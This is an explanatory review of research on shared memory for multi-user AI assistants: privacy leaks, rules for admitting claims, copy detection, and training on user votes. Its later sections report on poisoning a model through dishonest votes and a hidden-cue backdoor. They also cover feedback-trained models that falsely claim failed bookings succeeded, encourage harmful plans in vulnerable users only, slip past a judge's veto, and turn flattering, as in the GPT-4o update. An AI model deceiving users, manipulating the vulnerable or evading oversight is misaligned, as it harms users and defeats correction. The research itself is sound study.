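Share-all beat ShareMem on some measures of consistency in VitaBench, where each agent tried all 771 tasks three times. With DeepSeek v4-flash, Share-all completed 330 tasks at least once, and ShareMem completed 329. Share-all also completed more tasks on all three tries with Gemma 4 (34, against 31 for ShareMem) and Gemini 3 Flash (45 against 38). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, as is ShareMem's gain of 0.2 points over Local with DeepSeek on MemoryCode.

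Hu and colleagues also checked how often Share-all failed because the agent had used another user's preference. They confirmed this in about 3.5% of the failures on VitaBench and 3.4% on MemoryCode, though the figure for Gemma on MemoryCode was 10.7%. They counted only cases that a language model confirmed three times, so they may have missed some. Other users' preferences can also do harm by displacing the current user's. When Hu and colleagues removed the reserved slots, fewer than two of the ten preferences on average belonged to the current user, and scores fell. Both problems can be avoided by keeping other users' preferences out of the search, which is more reliable than labelling them.

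### When another user's experience helps

The main Mind2Web test suited sharing unusually well. Hu and colleagues assigned the tasks so that no user had earlier experience of the website in the test, while another user did. They then reassigned the same tasks among the users and repeated the test with the model Qwen 3.6:

| Tasks for which the user already had experience of the website | ShareMem's gain over Local |
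|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
| 99% | −0.1 points |

Sharing therefore mainly helps people do things they haven't done before. A developer could let an agent consult the shared store only when the user's own history contains nothing relevant, which would also give other people's habits fewer chances to spread.

The gain also depended on good examples. In the main test, the agents learned from human demonstrations, but when Hu and colleagues replaced these with an agent's own attempts, including failed ones, ShareMem's lead over Local fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. An assistant in ordinary use would learn largely from its own attempts, so the smaller figure may be more realistic unless the developer can filter out failures.

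Hu and colleagues tested a filter that let agents learn only from attempts with enough correct steps. The agents started with no procedures. When at least half the steps had to be right, ShareMem led Local by 0.7 points. Raising the requirement to 90% increased the lead to 2.8 points. ShareMem gained about one point, and Local lost about one as its supply of examples shrank. The correct steps were known in the benchmark, but an assistant often has only the user's reaction to judge by.

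The benchmarks also supplied the scope of each procedure, which was a website, a type of service, or coding in general. On Mind2Web, ignoring these scopes lowered Qwen's score by 0.9 points and raised Gemma's by 0.2, so most of the benefit came from sharing itself. None of the scopes described the user, so a procedure could be labeled as applying to museum bookings, but not as working only for school parties.

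### Learning what to share and what to adapt

ShareMem's designers decided in advance to share procedures but not preferences. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HiPS, a system that learns part of this boundary. HiPS learns rules for taking notes about users, such as keeping the full history of a changed preference instead of only the latest version. It starts with shared rules and writes personal ones for users the shared rules seem to fit badly.

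HiPS applies a personal rule to everyone once at least 60% of the users with personal rules have a version of it and there is some evidence that it works. This quorum doesn't count users without personal rules, so if only five of twenty users had them, three could change the rules for all twenty.

The evidence for a rule r comes partly from a score that compares the agent's success when it follows the rule with its success when it doesn't:

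score(r) = |P(success if followed) − P(success if not followed)|

The formula takes the absolute value, so a rule that lowers success by ten points scores as highly as one that raises it by ten. A language model also reviews the rules and may catch harmful ones, but a developer using this method would do better to keep the sign.

Personal rules raised accuracy by an average of six points in a test with long conversation histories. The effect varied widely between simulated users, from a gain of 18.6 points for a finance enthusiast to a loss of 3.3 for a marketing specialist, for whom the shared rules already worked well. On another benchmark, with different users, removing the step that moves rules between the personal and shared levels lowered the score by 19 points, while removing personal rules altogether lowered it by only four. Personal rules may therefore do more harm than good for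 new users unless the system also learns which rules apply widely.

Some systems share only procedures. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the work of eight simulated users into one library and tested each new procedure overnight before releasing it to everyone. Over six days, scores rose in all four reported task categories, with search rising from 23% to 35%. The study didn't compare these users with agents that learned alone, so the improvement may come more from learning and testing than from sharing.

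Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *FederatedSkill*, with three agents that ran on different language models. The agents uploaded changes to their procedures but kept the records of their work private. A central agent then either wrote one common procedure for each type of task or adapted what it had learned to each agent. Each of the three agents attempted 41 tasks, which made 123 attempts per method. They succeeded 56 times after learning alone, 61 times with the common procedures, and 74 times with the adapted ones.

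So most of the benefit came from adapting what the agents shared. But one model's success rate at auditing distribution centres fell from 75% to 50% with adapted procedures, a difference of two tasks out of eight. Three agents are also too few to show how the method would work for thousands of users.

### Information meant for only some people

Sharing information can also harm the person who supplied it, even if it is true and useful to others. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, wrote 265 workplace scenarios in which cooperative users share a system of agents. They labelled each fact by whether the task required it and which users could see it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

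In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, each user had a separate agent. Giving the agents both private and shared memory increased the share of necessary facts they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on how strongly their instructions stressed privacy. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent or memory rose from 15–28% to 36–50%. Gupta and colleagues counted a fact if it leaked in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower.

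When a single agent handled everyone's information, it almost never passed on personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it passed on 36% of the private details attached to facts it needed. Telling an agent to share only what is relevant therefore does little to protect details such as why someone is busy at a certain hour. Disclosures fell substantially when Gupta and colleagues gave the agent a privacy warning and a version of each fact without the private detail, but they had to know in advance which details to remove.

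## Experiments on rules for admitting claims to shared memory

A memory that several users' assistants read needs a rule for deciding which claims go into it. PerMIT counts endorsements and ShareMem relies on instructions to a language model, but neither checks whether two claims rest on the same source. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well different rules handle claims that share a source. Its Correlated Promotion Benchmark follows a claim from its source document, through the shared memory, to the answer that someone later receives.

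### How the benchmark works

Six AI agents share a memory for six rounds. In some rounds, an agent receives a short document, such as a notice that a county board has appointed a new head. Each agent also reads the beliefs already in the shared memory, then proposes claims and lists the documents that support them. For each claim, the rule under test either promotes it, asks for more evidence, keeps it private or abstains. Other agents can see a claim only if it is promoted. At the end, a reader uses only the shared memory to answer a question, or replies "unknown" if the memory doesn't help.

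Li and colleagues invented the facts and wrote the documents, so they know which claims are true and each document's lineage, meaning which other documents it copies, if any. The rules have no access to this information. Because the facts are invented, a model can't answer from its training, but the results also can't show how often such failures happen among real users. The agents only pass on what they read, whereas a person who reports that a museum door is locked may have seen it firsthand.

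The main rules were:

- **Share everything.** The rule promotes every claim.
- **Majority vote.** Despite the name, one supporting document is enough if nothing visible contradicts the claim.
- **Two independent sources.** The rule merges documents with nearly the same wording, then promotes the claim only if at least two supporting documents remain.
- **Source-type gate.** The rule promotes a claim if a recent document of an authoritative type, such as an official register, supports it and nothing contradicts it.
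- **Model as judge.** A language model reads the claim, the documents it cites and the existing shared beliefs, then chooses one of the four actions.

Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model served as the agents, the reader and, where there was one, the judge. The table gives the range across the four models.

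| Rule | False claims promoted | True claims promoted | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

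The percentage of false answers is out of all configurations, including those with no false claim, which is why it stays below 50% even when everything is shared. The percentage of true answers is out of only the configurations in which a true answer existed.

### What each rule let through

The source-type gate did best, with the reader giving a false answer 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 47% for nearly all the other rules that still let the reader answer. The exception was Claude Opus 5 as judge, at 19%, but with that judge the reader found the true answer only 40% of the time. The gate's success depended on reliable document labels. It led to the true answer in 90% of the scenarios where an official document confirmed the truth, and in none of those that required combining a background fact with later news.

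Using a model as judge reduced the number of promotions without making them more accurate. Llama promoted 33% of false claims and 32% of true ones, and Claude Opus 5 promoted 47% of false claims and 44% of true ones. Qwen promoted everything. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that all read one feed. The agents accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

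With Llama's agents, majority vote refused 89% of false claims, mostly because the agents had restated them without citing a document. Yet the reader still gave the false answer 45% of the time, almost as often as when the agents shared everything. The agents proposed the same falsehoods repeatedly, and admitting one copy to shared memory was enough to mislead the reader. A developer who measures only the share of false claims refused could therefore think a rule is much safer than it is.

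Requiring two independent sources kept out most false claims, but also at least 87% of true ones. The set-up probably explains much of the loss of true claims. Sources were counted only from the documents that a claim cited and the beliefs already in the store, not from claims withheld earlier, so if two agents proposed the same claim from different documents, each proposal had only one source. In the 60 configurations of the main test, the rule promoted no claims, true or false, with any model. All its promotions came from configurations in which one agent received two documents at once. An assistant that kept one visitor's report of a locked museum could count it when a second visitor reported the same thing, so it would not have to reject so many true claims.

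Li and colleagues also tested parts of two existing memory systems. Mem0 merges new memories with similar old ones. Merging absorbed 86% of promoted claims with Llama, but a false belief remained in the store about as often as before. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and with existing memories. It refused 18% of false claims with Llama and at most 1% with the other models, because a false claim that accurately repeats a false document passes the check.

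### What the reader did with a false belief

When the store held one false belief and no competing true one, the reader repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of 553 tests, depending on the model. This is close to a worst case, because the reader's instructions described the shared beliefs as vetted and ruled out using anything else. An assistant that can check the museum's website could do better, provided it doesn't skip the check when it finds a shared belief.

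A true belief alongside the false one made a large difference. The reader then gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 29%. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false answer 16% of the time and Qwen 60%. But all these tests used one type of scenario, in which two agents receive conflicting documents and an official record later confirms the true one. The wording of that record ("Local records confirm that...") may have helped the reader choose. The true belief also seemed to protect less as false beliefs accumulated. When there were at least three false beliefs beside one true belief, the reader gave only a false answer in 42% of 24 tests.

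Li and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the feedback loop in which agents read a shared belief and propose it again. When they stopped Claude Opus 5's agents from reading the shared memory, the number of claims per configuration fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the total number of false beliefs written fell only from 28 to 27. Most of the agents' apparent agreement had come from reading one another, but this added almost no new false beliefs. The comparison used the rule that shares everything, which promotes claims without requiring agreement. A rule that counts supporters could be more vulnerable to the loop, but nobody has yet run the comparison with one.

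### One false claim in three forms

Suppose a travel blog wrongly says that a museum is closed on Mondays, a second website takes the claim from it, and an agent reads both. The second website might repeat the blog's sentence word for word, paraphrase it, or paraphrase it on a page that the system labels as an official register. Li and colleagues tested these three cases with facts they invented. The table shows how often the agent gave the false answer.

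| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Two independent sources, with the true lineage supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure covers ten configurations per model, and only two of the models ran the last rule. Small differences, such as those between the judge's three results, could easily be due to chance, but the jumps from 0% to around 70% are too large for that.

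The rule requiring two sources detected copying by matching text, so it caught the exact copy but missed most reworded ones. The gate did not detect copying. It refused both ordinary web pages because of their type, and accepted the same false claim once the label changed. An assistant that used such a gate would need to assign the labels itself, for example by verifying which account belongs to the museum. If it treated users as official because they wrote "I work there", a liar could easily get a false claim accepted.

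A version that merged documents by meaning instead of wording reduced false answers to 10% for reworded copies and 15% for those labelled authoritative. It still promoted nearly all the claims with independent support, presumably because those documents differed in content. Independent reports from users may not differ in content. For example, two visitors who separately found the door locked could both write "closed on Monday", and software that merges reports by meaning would count them as one report.

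### How shared mistakes reveal copying

The idea of discounting copies comes from research on combining databases. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, noticed that shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. There is usually one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so independent sources will often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake.

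Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε, there are n equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies any given answer with probability c. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is

ε²/n if they are independent, and cε + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies the other

Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8 in their test on real data. With these values, the probability of one shared mistake is 0.04% without copying and 16% with copying, which makes it 400 times as likely if there is copying. A shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely.

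Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong, and that depends on knowing which sources are copies. The algorithm therefore estimates how likely it is that one source in each pair copied the other, recounts the votes with suspected copies discounted, and uses the new winners to estimate the copying again. It repeats this until the winners stop changing.

The test used the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. On 100 books that the researchers could check against the covers, a simple vote gave the right list 71% of the time. Discounting copied lists raised this to 83%, and also giving more weight to accurate stores raised it to 87%. In simulations, weighting sources by accuracy without looking for copying did worse than a simple vote, because a source with many copiers appears accurate. A developer who weights users by their track record could make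 the same mistake.

This method would be harder to apply to an assistant's users than to bookstores. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common, and most pairs of users will have reported on even fewer of the same things. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a museum opens on Mondays, also give weaker clues. Because only one wrong answer is possible, the same formula makes a shared mistake just 4.2 times as likely with copying as without it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also points out that this kind of method analyses all the data together, whereas a live memory has to decide about each claim as it arrives.

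Attackers can also avoid looking like copies. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, even 1,000 false sources that copied one another completely couldn't change a single answer against 25 ordinary sources. Four were enough when they were mostly accurate about everything else and copied only 80% of their answers. (Changing five answers at once took more than 700.)

Li and colleagues tested a version of the 2009 method in their benchmark. With three of the four models, it made exactly the same decisions as the simpler rule requiring two sources. Both spotted copies by comparing wording in the same way, so the result is little evidence of how well an assistant could learn from shared mistakes.

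### Why perfect knowledge of copying isn't enough

The rule that used the true lineage never promoted a claim when the second document was a copy, whether the claim was true or false. When the second document was independent, the rule promoted false claims in 95% of configurations and true claims in 90%, so counting the sources correctly was not enough to separate true claims from false ones.

In the Bayesian calculation for the museum, lineage shows which likelihood ratios to multiply but not how large they are. Two visitors who each tried the wrong entrance would give independent reports that were both wrong.

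Independent agreement is still better evidence than these results might suggest. To compare the two, Li and colleagues created as many cases where independent sources agree on a falsehood as cases where they agree on a truth, but these wouldn't be equally common outside the benchmark. With Dong and colleagues' values, two independent sources agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 0.04% of the time. Even if only one wrong answer were possible, they would be 16 times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one.

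A developer can obtain some of the lineage directly. They can check the assistant's logs to see whether it had already told a user that the museum was closed before the user "confirmed" it. The logs don't record what the user read elsewhere, but the assistant can ask. Relying on agents to declare their sources is less safe. Li and colleagues told their agents to name any shared belief that a claim relied on, but the models differed so much in what they declared that the researchers treat the counts as a minimum.

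Recording reasons also helps when circumstances change. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a memory that stores what each conclusion depends on, so that an agent can check those reasons before reusing the conclusion. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks, but only to the extent that the agent had recorded the reasons.

### Sending doubtful claims to a reviewer

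*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a system that adds human review. To assess a claim, GovMem groups observations that share a source, prompt or tool, looks for evidence against the claim, and checks whether it applies to the intended situation. It then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. In a synthetic test, 60% of the claims promoted because they were repeated often were wrong. GovMem reduced this to 4% while promoting 96% of the good claims, and sent 15% of all claims for review.

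On 120 claims from records of the researchers' own project, people decided which were safe to promote:

| Rule | Promoted claims that were unsafe | Safe claims promoted without review | Claims sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the source and scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GovMem | 3% | 45% | 69% |
| Review every claim whose sources may be connected | 3% | 88% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |

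GovMem's 3% is one unsafe claim among the 31 it promoted. On the claims held back for testing, the figure was 11%, with a wide margin of error. The much simpler rule of reviewing every claim with possibly connected sources was just as safe overall and left people with less work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest GovMem mainly for systems that need a detailed record of why they accepted a claim.

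Results from other people's coding agents were much worse. Two reviewers examined 133 claims, including 72 that GovMem's approach would have promoted, and judged none safe to promote automatically. They rejected all 11 that had passed an additional verification check. The supposed evidence was often standard output from a testing program, or the agent's own account of a failed repair. Qi and colleagues had picked these claims because they were suspicious or important, so an ordinary sample should not be expected to have the same success rate of 0 out of 133. Before settling their differences, the reviewers chose the same label only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a claim or leave it for further review.

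People could not review half of all the claims made to an assistant with millions of users. A developer could have them review only the claims that would affect many users or do serious harm, and hold the rest until more reports come in.

### Discounting copies when the assistant answers

An assistant could also keep all the reports and decide how much they count only when somebody asks. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, built CAMA, which works this way. It retrieves ten memories and estimates which of them rest on the same evidence, using their content and any record of their sources. It weights each group of related memories by reliability, regardless of the group's size. CAMA also calculates an effective number of sources from these groups, much like the effective sample size. If the number is too low, CAMA can search for different evidence or trace a memory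 back to its source, up to three times.

Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on questions where copies of a wrong answer outnumbered independent evidence for the right one. On the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CAMA answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for majority voting and 60.7% for the best existing alternative. Adding more copies changed CAMA's answer in 7.8% of cases and majority voting's in 44.8%. CAMA answered 63.4% correctly without any record of sources and 48.2% without the grouping.

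The researchers made the copies by paraphrasing and summarizing existing memories, and trained CAMA on examples of the same kind. Real users repeat what they have heard in less predictable ways. The test also guaranteed some evidence for the right answer, which an assistant can't assume.

Waiting until somebody asks helps the assistant judge whether two reports duplicate each other, because that may depend on the question. Two users who quote the same leaflet about a museum's opening hours add only one piece of evidence about those hours, but if one quotes the hours and the other the ticket price, both reports are useful to someone planning a visit. If the assistant later discovers that two reports came from the same blog, its next answer can reflect this, with no stored conclusion to correct. But the assistant has to reassess the reports for every question, and its searches can still return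 other users' reports even if they are private or false.

### Asking, keeping a claim private and abstaining

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, asking for evidence, keeping a claim private and abstaining all left the reader with the same store. Nobody answered the requests for evidence, so the experiment shows what an assistant loses by withholding a claim but not what it could gain by following it up.

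An assistant can get evidence from follow-up questions that it can't get by counting votes. If a user says that the museum is closed on Mondays, the assistant can ask whether they saw this themselves and whether there was a notice. The answers may reveal that several reports came from the same source, or they may make the user's report much stronger evidence. A photograph that was 1,000 times as likely if the museum was closed than if it was open would count as much as three independent reports that were each 10 times as likely.

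If the assistant keeps a claim private, it can use the claim for the person who made it and also save it as evidence in case others say the same. The two uses need separate records, because a report can't serve as evidence for other users unless the assistant can count it later. *MemTX* (2026) describes a suitable memory, in which a claim starts as a raw observation and can become tentative, then validated, then committed. The system can also quarantine a claim that fails a check and revoke one that turns out to be wrong. The benchmark offered similar ways to correct the shared memory, but none of the rules used them, so all 1,695 false beliefs that the rules promoted stayed in it.

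Abstaining is most useful when good sources conflict. The assistant could then tell the next visitor that the museum's website lists it as open on Mondays but that someone recently found the door locked. This passes on the report without turning it into a shared belief that the museum is closed.

Models differ in when they use these options. On 400 test cases that Li and colleagues assembled mostly from public fact-checking data, Qwen asked for more evidence 56% of the time and never kept a claim private, while Claude Opus 5 kept 54% of claims private. No model abstained in any of the high-stakes cases that called for it. Two simple statistical classifiers, trained on 600 similar cases, chose the intended action about 65% of the time, compared with 48% for the best model and 37% for the best fixed rule. A formula defined the intended actions, so the classifiers may partly have learned that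 formula rather than good judgement.

Whether an assistant should check an outside source or ask the user depends on who would know the answer. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, distinguish facts that an outside source can settle, such as a restaurant's hours, from questions that only the user can settle, such as what "make it like last time" refers to. With a basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized 16 of 18 cases that needed an outside check, but only 6 of 12 that needed a question to the user. All four models they tested were better at recognizing the first kind of case under every prompt, though most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

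The small model Gemma4-E4B also chose the right action less often when it had to call a tool (16% of the time) than when it chose between written labels (63%). With tools, it saved the claim to memory in 41 of 70 cases and never asked the user anything. The two prompts differed in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Developers should still test the version of the assistant that can write to memory, because an assistant that describes a cautious policy may not follow it.

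## Experiments and company reports on training from user votes

Rules for admitting claims to shared memory apply to stated claims, whereas a vote leaves the user's reason unstated. A user who gives a thumbs-down to "The museum is open on Mondays" may have found the door locked, or may have wanted a shorter answer or a different day. Training can turn millions of such votes into changes in a model without anyone deciding what any of them meant.

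### How votes become a reward signal

Meta has described one such process in detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so they first built a reward model, a second model that predicts how likely any answer is to get one:

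reward = probability of a heart, given the conversation and the answer

The reward model was trained on a million answers, 100,000 of which had hearts. For each answer, it predicts the probability p that the user gave a heart. The training penalty is −log p if the user did and −log(1 − p) if not. An answer that helped a user who didn't react is therefore labeled the same as one that annoyed the user.

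The reward model can score answers that no user has seen. To train the chatbot, Han and colleagues had it write four answers to each prompt, picked the one that scored best, and adjusted the chatbot to make that answer more likely. Two other reward models, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety.

All users get the same trained model, so a change caused by some users' heart reactions reaches everyone once the company releases it. The model has no record of which users caused the change, because Meta removed identifying details from the conversations, the reward model condensed a million examples into one scoring rule, and the chatbot learned only from the scores. A developer who kept a log of each user's votes could retrain without a suspicious user's votes. But the developer would first have to suspect the right user, and one training run in this study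 took 256 high-end chips one to two days.

### What the hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot with real users, each on at least a million prompts. The versions differed only in how heavily training weighted predicted hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
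| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. It is too large to be due to chance, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. The calculation treated every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts. If that made the effective sample size just 15% smaller, the 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant.

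The chatbot became more cheerful, and it also began to say goodbye before chats had ended. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one conversation the version with the highest weight answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells. A heart on a goodbye accurately reflected the user's reaction at that moment, but the reward model had no way to limit it to similar moments.

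The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. For example, training on it might make an assistant sound friendlier when giving a museum's opening hours without making it more likely to give the correct hours.

### Planting a false fact with one user's votes

Someone could also vote dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one person with an ordinary account could change what a model tells everybody. The person can't write the model's answers, but can get it to produce a false statement some of the time and then vote for the false version. The researchers simulated these votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained a model on the result. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta and checked the results with another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

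In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 pieces of feedback came from the attacker. The model then either chose between a true and a false answer or answered freely.

| What the attacker voted for | Model chose it from two options | Model produced it when answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5% before, 65% after | No effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No effect |
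| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The 65% figure comes from the stronger of two versions of the attack. The weaker version reached 51%, which is about chance with two options, so it stopped the model from rejecting the invented animal but did not make the model favour the claim.

Users mostly ask an assistant open questions, so the last column matters more. The false facts did not appear there even when 2,000 of the 5,000 votes were dishonest. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 votes were dishonest, 16% of answers contained false statements. Insecure code was much easier to promote, presumably because the model already knew how to write it and the votes only had to make it do so habitually. One person's votes are therefore more likely to do serious harm to how an assistant carries out tasks than to what it tells people about a museum.

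The attack barely changed the model's results on the usual tests. The model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only for a loss of ability would have released the model.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 dishonest votes for false news among 10,000 ordinary pieces of feedback, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary votes don't counteract the dishonest ones because they concern other subjects.

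Two hundred votes from one person agree perfectly with one another, so the formula for effective sample size gives 200/(1 + 199), or one independent report. The training counted them as 200 independent reports. Limiting how many votes per person enter the training data would correct this, but the attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

### How close the experiment is to a real product

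The training method made a large difference. Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single votes, making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. When the researchers switched to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, the model chose the invented animal 11% of the time, compared with 51% to 65% with KTO, and produced it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the effects of the two methods comparable.

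DPO rewards a change in the relative probability of two answers. For a question x and an answer y, define

r(x, y) = log(probability of y after training / probability of y before training)

Training is meant to make r larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Suppose the false answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, while the true answer's falls from 50% to 40%. By this measure, the model has moved strongly towards the false answer, but it still gives that answer only once in a hundred times.

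*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. A tenth of the preference pairs trained models to express a negative opinion of AI in response to a hidden cue. After DPO, the attack succeeded in 30% of tests with the Pythia model and 7% with Qwen, although both models had learned to prefer the planted answers when comparing pairs. The attacker could write the training examples, which an ordinary user can't do.

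Several other features of the experiment made the attack easier than it would be against a large company. The models had seven billion parameters and learned only from votes in that round of training. Nobody filtered the votes, looked for repeated messages or limited any one person's share of them. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5 to produce the false statement in 43% of attempts, so a stronger model doesn't prevent the first step of the attack. But they did not train GPT-5 on the votes or test a system like Meta's, in which votes pass through a separate reward model before they affect the chatbot.

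The attack remains plausible because it uses only buttons that products already have. Whether it would work on a particular assistant depends on how the developer selects and weights votes. A developer could find out by planting harmless invented facts in a test copy of its system.

### When a few users reward harmful answers

Votes can also do damage when every voter is a real person giving an honest opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by another language model. After each round of votes, the researchers trained the model again and collected votes on the new version.

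The model soon learned to get approval by harmful means. When a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed the booking had succeeded. When users asked for support for a plan to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them. Larger models from another company, Google's Gemma 2 family, showed the same kinds of behaviour.

In those experiments, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

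Training produced this split because it earned more approval than treating all users the same way. A model that could tell the two groups apart could win the approval of the 2% by encouraging them, without losing the approval of the 98% who wanted sound advice.

The split also explains why averages looked normal. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model behaves badly with all of them and nobody else, only 2% of its answers are bad, and a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no bad answers. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language are even less likely to detect the behavior, because their questions don't include a vulnerable user's background. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on those tests as it did before training.

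None of the protections against false reports would help here. If an assistant has a million users, 2% is 20,000 real people voting sincerely and independently. Their votes would meet any quorum and pass any test for copying or false accounts. The votes accurately show that these people liked the answer, but the developer needs to know whether it was good for them.

Williams and colleagues tried an outside veto, in which a judge reads each conversation and removes harmful ones from the training data even if the user approved. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show how trained people would perform as judges. The veto often reduced the harm, but none of its four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy conversations, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge had let through. In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from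 lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The judge missed this more easily than an outright lie.

Adding safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking. The model's written reasoning was also misleading, since it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

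These results come from simulated users, which limits what they can show about real ones. The researchers chose what the vulnerable users would reward, and they describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. Later evidence from real users makes the basic concern more credible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Anthropic's Claude for conversations with the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave higher scores to the more disempowering answers.

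This shows that real votes can contain the kind of approval that Williams and colleagues had to simulate, though not that training on votes made Claude worse or that any model learned to pick out vulnerable people. In Meta's live test, the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user's approval of an answer is probably a poor measure of whether it helped.

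### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users. The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model of a service with 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

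Besides complimenting users, OpenAI's model supported their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

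An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without anyone removing the old one. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the vote-based signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If votes have weight w, the totals are

candid: 0.7 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.8w

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w exceeds one-third. A modest increase in w can therefore change which answer training favours, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

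OpenAI ran an A/B test of the update with a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. The test measured votes, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. The new reward signal also came from votes, so the test mostly measured what training had already optimized for. The company's other tests looked good too, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

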